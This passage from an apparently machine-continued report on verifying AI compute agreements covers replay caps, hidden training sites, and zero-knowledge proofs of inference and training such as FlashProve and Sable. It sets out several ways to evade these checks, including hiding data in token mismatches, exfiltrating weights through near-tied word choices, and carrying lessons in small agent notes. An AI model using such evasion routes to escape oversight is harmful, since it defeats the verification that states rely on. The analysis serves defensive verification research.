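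| Operations | $2N\times10^{6}$ | $6N\times10^{12}$ | 3 million |
| Data needed to reproduce a single later step ($N$ = 1 trillion) | 2 megabytes | 12 terabytes | 6 million |

The last row matters most. An operator could easily make each training step as short as a request, but it would then have to input the current weights and optimizer state at every step, because the fixed copy contains only the original ones.

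The operator could instead try cutting the calculation into pieces small enough to fit within the input limit. Most of the work in training is multiplying large tables of numbers. A 2-megabyte input can hold two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 one-byte numbers, and multiplying them takes 2 billion operations. At 10 megabytes per second, a rack could receive five such inputs and perform 10 billion operations on them each second. Without the traffic limit, a rack of 72 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations per second, could do about 7 million times as much. The proposal therefore holds up well against this attack, provided that it caps total traffic as well as the size of each input.

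It is weaker for small changes to an existing model. Low-rank adaptation can reuse the fixed copy for everything except the weights it adds. If the added weights take up 100 megabytes, they are only 50 times the input limit, and a smaller set might fit. Reuter and colleagues limit their claim to frontier training, so this doesn't refute it, but an agreement that bans all training would need further measures.

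The limits also have to leave room for legitimate services. If users may upload a gigabyte of video, the ratio in the last row falls from 6 million to 12,000. That margin is still wide for a trillion-parameter model, but a model with 100 million parameters would need only about 1.2 gigabytes and would almost fit within the limit. The operator will want to replace its fixed copy from time to time. If it could do so every day without anyone's approval, each new copy could carry the progress of a secret training run.

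The claim is hardest to assess for training algorithms designed to evade the test. The margins above assume that training works as it does now, with large gradients and a large state. Some methods try random variations of a model and keep those that score well. These methods use no gradients and can exchange much less data. They currently seem a poor way to train a large model from scratch, but an argument based on the size of gradients doesn't rule them out.

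### When inference is part of training

Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between inference and training that all these checks rely on, because a developer could generate a model's attempts at tasks on its monitored servers while a small hidden site calculates the updates to the model.

Caps and replay make this harder if the monitored servers run the model in training, but according to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* it would still be feasible under current prototypes. The servers don't need every new version at once, and a developer needs only the most informative attempts, so it might get enough of them out within the roughly 1% of traffic that replay tolerates as noise. The article names three measures, any one of which would probably make current algorithms impractical:

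- Wiping the memory every few minutes.
- Reducing what can hide in the tolerance of replay to 0.01% of the traffic. In one study, reinforcement learning already began to suffer when it used only one attempt in 16, and this limit would leave one in 10,000.
- Showing that the declared work accounts for more than 95% of the servers' computing or memory.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of verification researchers, mentions a proposal by Mauricio Baker of RAND that would serve the third purpose. The proposal relies on memory challenges, or proofs of erasure, to show what a data centre is doing. If the approved model and random data fill nearly all of the memory, there is no room for a second model.

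The article's guess is that finding a way around such measures would take at least a year, unless AI systems speed up the research. The article is based on about a week's investigation, and its author later became more optimistic that engineers could build the replay and memory checks at short notice.

None of the three measures helps if the servers run an approved model and the hidden site trains a different model on its outputs. The inference on the servers passes replay and is fully compartmentalised. The verifier could limit how much output any one recipient receives, but companies have good reasons to generate data in bulk, such as to test software.

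A hidden site's size limits what it could do with the data. A comment on *additional research for plan a* cites a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would perform $10^{24}$ operations in under half an hour. If the estimate is roughly right, finding undeclared data centres matters more than restricting the declared ones.

A model can also improve without any change to its weights. An AI agent that fails at a task can write a short note on what to do next time, and every copy of the agent can read it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* compares this to a person who trips over a shoelace. A video of the fall would be a large file, but the lesson, to tie the shoe, takes only a few words. Such notes are small enough to pass through even the tightest cap, and reloading them after a wipe takes almost no time.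 An agreement would have to say whether this counts as training, and if it does, the agreement would ban a feature that many ordinary users want.

Cankaya argues in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* that knowing how compute is split between training and inference is not enough to prevent covert AI development or deployment. A data centre could comply with an inference-only rule while using an approved model solely to design its successor. If the agreement is meant to slow AI research as well as training, the verifier needs evidence about individual requests, so it must again rely on replay with access to the contents.

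## Zero-knowledge proofs in place of access to secrets

Replay needs a machine that reads the weights and the conversation, and rival states can't easily agree on whose machine that should be. A zero-knowledge proof would make that agreement unnecessary. The prover runs the model on its own chips and attaches a mathematical proof that the answer was computed correctly. The verifier checks the proof on its own computer and never sees the weights.

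Such a proof system needs three properties. Soundness stops false claims from passing, zero knowledge protects the prover's secrets, and *completeness* means that an honest prover with a true claim can convince the verifier. (In the rest of compute verification, completeness means that an operator has declared all of its work.) Cryptographers define zero knowledge by requiring that someone without the secret could produce messages that look just like the prover's, which ensures that the messages don't reveal the secret.

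### From a forward pass to a list of equations

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim about a model's answer as

$$y=F(W,x,r),$$

where $W$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the prompt, $r$ for the random seed and $y$ for the answer. $F$ is the model's architecture, including its rules for rounding and for choosing words. The verifier knows everything except $W$, for which it has only a commitment. Proving the claim takes five steps:

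1. The prover commits to the weights, once for many answers.
2. Programmers translate $F$ into a *circuit*, a long list of equations that tie each intermediate value to the values it depends on.
3. The prover runs the model, records the intermediate values and commits to them. They stay private.
4. Random numbers combine the equations into a few that are quick to check. The prover usually gets these numbers by hashing its own commitments, so it can't choose them freely and anyone can check the proof later.
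5. The verifier checks the combined equations against the commitments, the prompt and the answer.

An old method called Freivalds' algorithm shows why step 4 saves so much work. Suppose the prover claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The verifier picks a random column of numbers, say 1 and 2. Multiplying it by the second table gives 17 and 23, and multiplying that by the first gives 63 and 143. Multiplying the claimed result by 1 and 2 also gives 63 and 143, so the claim passes. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 145 and the claim would have failed. For tables of 1,000 by 1,000, this check takes 3 million multiplications, while recomputing the result takes a billion. Proof systems for language models use related methods that also work on committed numbers.

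For steps that aren't multiplications or additions, such as the functions between layers, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table. For a 16,384-token text and a model with 32 billion parameters, Solberg counts about 600 billion committed values and 700 billion table lookups.

The equations also hold only in modular arithmetic, where numbers start again from zero on reaching a fixed prime. If the prime were 7, then 3 × 4 would equal 5, and a prover could pass off 5 as the product. Solberg uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and adds limits that keep every quantity below it.

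### What the verifier still has to trust

If the proof passes, it doesn't matter who made the prover's chips or what software ran on them. The prover also doesn't have to load its weights onto a machine that a rival built. The approach still depends on other assumptions.

One assumption is that the cryptography holds. Solberg puts the chance of a false claim passing verification at $2^{-103}$, about one in $10^{31}$, if the hash function behaves ideally.

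The circuit must also be right, and this is probably the weaker point. If the programmers forget the equation requiring the chosen word to have the highest score, the prover can put any word in the answer and still produce a valid proof. To address this risk, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), Anthropic and its collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare verified the design of FlashProve with Lean, a proof assistant that checks mathematical arguments mechanically. They also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test. But they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

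Finally, the prompt and answer in the proof must be the ones that actually entered and left the machine. Otherwise, a prover could invent a harmless conversation and produce a valid proof of it. The network taps described earlier would supply hashes of the real traffic, and the circuit can include the hashing, so the verifier doesn't see the conversation either. The hashing adds little to the work of proving. It takes about 2.3 million equations for 20 kilobytes of text, by the figures in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang). About 26,000 of a model's multiplications would take as many equations, and the model performs billions of multiplications for each token.

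The prover also has to trust the system. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, and the time it takes to generate a proof might reveal information about the weights.

### Costs in 2026

In 2024, zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, took about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor for the much smaller GPT-2, according to Solberg. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still called such proofs infeasible for large models. Some figures published since are projections. *NanoZK* (2026), for example, measured small circuits and extrapolated to GPT-2.

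Two systems from November 2026 come with measurements on much larger models.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | 32 billion parameters |
| Speed on one chip | 110 tokens per second | 44 tokens per second |
| Computing time compared with running the model | 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
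| Size of a proof | 19 megabytes | 111–500 megabytes |
| Time to check a proof | 17–21 seconds | 19–56 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

A Sable proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. But Sable leaves out the masking that makes a proof zero-knowledge, and Solberg warns that secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. He intends it for models with public weights, where a verifier could also check an answer by rerunning the model.

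FlashProve is the more relevant of the two for rival states. Infobae reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, while FlashProve would take about nine seconds at its normal speed. It reaches that speed by proving many requests together. For a single request, *Maverick* (2026), which proposes a lighter check for customers, cites 58.8 seconds. FlashProve also needs about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, after which it can prove roughly 16 million requests.

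### Proving a random sample

Nobody has to prove every answer. The prover can commit to all of its traffic first and generate proofs only for the answers that the verifier then picks, as with replay. This makes even a very slow prover look useful. In an informal experiment with tiny models, proving a token took over a million times as long as computing it. If a data centre sets aside 0.1% of its computing for proofs, it can prove

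$$\frac{0.001}{10^6}=10^{-9}$$

of its tokens, or one in a billion. A cheater would then have a 95% chance of being caught after about three billion false tokens. At two bytes each, those could carry 6 gigabytes, less than 1% of a one-terabyte model.

The calculation leaves out the context. To choose the next token, a model uses intermediate values from all the earlier tokens, and the verifier cannot trust those values unless the proof covers them too. With 10,000 tokens of context, each proof takes 10,000 times as much work, and the rate falls to one token in $10^{13}$.

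At that rate the guarantee is nearly worthless. The 20,000-chip data centre, writing 2,000 tokens per second on each chip, would produce about one proof every three days. A thief needs $5\times10^{11}$ false tokens to send out a one-terabyte model, and the verifier would have about a 5% chance of picking at least one of them. If the verifier picked one token in a billion, it would pick about 500 of the false ones.

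But the correction is too harsh if one proof can cover a whole answer. Solberg's proofs do this, and Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that checking every token of a reply made no measurable difference to FlashProve's speed. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 tokens are the answer. The data centre can then prove one conversation in a billion. The thief needs 500 million false answers, so the chance of detection rises to about 39%, which is still low for a verifier.

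Faster provers would make a much bigger difference. With an overhead of 100 instead of a million, the same 0.1% of the computing would cover one conversation in 100,000. A cheater would have a 95% chance of being caught after about 300,000 false answers, which could carry 600 megabytes. No published system quite reaches this point, since FlashProve stops at 1,024 tokens and Sable doesn't hide the weights. But Sable took only about 8% longer per token on a text of 16,384 tokens than on one of 4,096, so length alone doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle.

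Proving answers to short requests already takes little compute. With FlashProve, one H100 chip would take about eight hours to prove a sample of 3,000 answers, which is enough to detect a cheating rate of 0.1% with 95% probability.

### The model that runs and the model in the proof

The bigger problem now is that FlashProve and Sable prove a slightly different computation from the one most servers run. Most servers use floating-point numbers. Freivalds' check adds these numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, so it would reject honest results. Both systems therefore replace the model with a version that uses only integers.

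The whole-number version of a model often disagrees with the original about the next token. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same top-scoring token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For FlashProve, he reports disagreement rates of 6.8% and 9.4% on two sets of text. These differences add up over a whole reply. Even with 93% agreement per token, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in a thousand times. Ticong writes that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's version at every position.

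A verifier could tolerate the mismatches, but a cheater could then hide data in them. In the informal experiment, about 0.3 bits could be hidden per token for several small models. At that rate, the 20,000-chip data centre could leak a one-terabyte model in about eight days, compared with 23 days under approximate replay.

The operator could instead serve the whole-number version to its users, which would remove the mismatch. The loss of quality looks bearable, since Solberg's versions of two newer Qwen models stayed within 1.7 points of the originals on two common tests of knowledge and arithmetic. A treaty could require operators to serve the whole-number version, although every operator would have to rebuild its inference software around the proof system. FlashProve also can't yet prove answers that involve random sampling, which many services use.

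A third possibility is to prove the floating-point arithmetic itself. *FlashProve-Next*, from an independent researcher, claims to do this for models as companies serve them. The method took 450 seconds of chip time on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and its fastest version still lacks a full demonstration that it reveals nothing.

### Checking a random path

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, published in March, give up some of the guarantee to get much faster. The prover commits to every intermediate value in the model's calculation. The verifier picks a random value in the output and asks for all the values in the previous layer that feed into it. It checks the sum

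$$a_j=\phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}a_i\Big),$$

where the $a_i$ are the earlier values, the $w_{ij}$ are the committed weights and $\phi$ is a fixed function. Then it picks one of the earlier values at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it arrives at the prompt.

Following a path through the computation connects the output to a prompt that the prover can't change. Checking isolated values would not be enough, because a forged calculation tends to go wrong only in the last layers. The prover's computing time falls from minutes to milliseconds.

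However, the verifier checks only a tiny part of the calculation. Anchuri and colleagues argue that a server running a substantially different model will fail, and no such server passed in their tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B. Three ways of forging the intermediate values also failed, but this evidence is experimental, and a state could look for other ways. A server that runs the right model but picks between near-tied words to smuggle out data would probably pass, since its intermediate values are genuine.

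The method also isn't zero-knowledge, because the prover reveals real values from inside the model. Anchuri and colleagues suggest ways to add this property later. For now, the method suits a customer who suspects a company of substituting a cheaper model, especially if the company would pay a penalty when caught. It is of little use to states that want to keep their model weights secret from each other.

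### Proofs of a training run

Training is harder to prove than inference because each step also includes the backward pass and the weight update. Most results so far concern fine-tuning or single steps. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a step with 2,048 tokens took about 17 seconds to prove with a small number of added weights and 31 seconds with twice as many. At 17 seconds per step, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take about two days. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took 16 to 131 seconds to prove training on a 512-token sample for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Committing to the weights took about two more minutes per billion parameters.

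Proving an entire large run this way would be far too expensive. Baker and colleagues estimated that it would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, so the $43 million run from the earlier example would cost over $21 trillion.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way around this. Their design combines the training records described earlier with taps and proofs:

1. Before training, the trainer commits to the data, the starting weights and a private description of the model and procedure.
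2. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. Taps hash the traffic between servers.
3. The auditor picks a step and some of its values at random.
4. The trainer repeats that step on its ordinary chips and proves that the chosen values follow from the committed ones.

The proof handles floating-point arithmetic directly by splitting each number into whole-number parts and checking the rounding rules. This takes about 90 equations per multiplication. The auditor can't check them all, so it samples 4,605 entries from each large table. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about $10^{-20}$. If the trainer changes a single entry in a table of 2,048 by 16,384, the chance of finding it is 0.014%. Sampling seems acceptable for counting operations, but it might miss a back door that needs few changes.

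Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the costs for a $100 million run of a model with 405 billion parameters:

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Making the training exactly repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million |
| Hashing the intermediate values | $0.5–1.5 million |
| Proof of a single operation | $12 |
| Proof of one full step | $14,000 (7 hours on 1,024 chips) |
| A mix of about 10,600 proofs, ten of them for full steps | $326,000 |

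The total is between 2% and 10% of the run. The estimated overhead of repeatability is based on measurements, but only with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. The speed of the proofs is assumed, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say the assumption may be optimistic.

Each proof can also carry a running total of operations and fail if the total exceeds a limit fixed in advance. A regulator could use this to enforce a compute threshold such as the EU's without learning the model's design. If a trainer secretly used twice the declared data, seven random checks would catch it with 99% confidence.

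They expect a working version in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for specially designed chips. The 36-month estimate looks ambitious given the 13 open problems they list. The riskiest is that nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of a backward pass in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, even for a model with a million parameters. If such a proof turns out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the system.

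The first version would also not cover much of today's frontier training, including reinforcement learning, training across several sites, and models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, as many leading ones do. Chips also sometimes flip a bit by accident. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of this size, and a single one looks the same as deliberate tampering.

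### Work that has no proof

Like replay, proofs can't reveal work that the operator didn't declare. They don't even show that the declared calculation took place in the data centre, because the operator could have done it anywhere.

The operator could try to prove that the declared work used nearly all of the available computing capacity, leaving no room for undeclared work. But writing answers typically uses less than half of a chip's arithmetic capacity, because the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. If half of the 20,000 chips' capacity remained unexplained, it could in principle reach the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations in about 12 days. The operator could fill the gap with pointless calculations, but that might slow down the service considerably.

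*Notes on software-based compute-usage verification* considers filling the memory instead, much like the memory checks described earlier. But a remote verifier can't tell which machines are replying and has to rely on the operator's count of them.

The proposal for training runs therefore depends on taps. Extra training steps would show up as extra traffic between servers, which the auditor could count without any proof. The taps don't capture traffic inside a server, but a server with eight chips, each performing $10^{15}$ operations per second, would need about ten years to reach $10^{24}$ operations at 40% utilisation. However, the auditor can rely on the count only if someone installs the taps, guards them and makes sure that no cable bypasses them.

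Anthropic suggests that regulators could use FlashProve to enforce a rule that companies serve only approved models. Customers could check each answer they receive. But if a company ran an unapproved model for its own researchers, no customer would receive those answers, and the company would not generate proofs for them.
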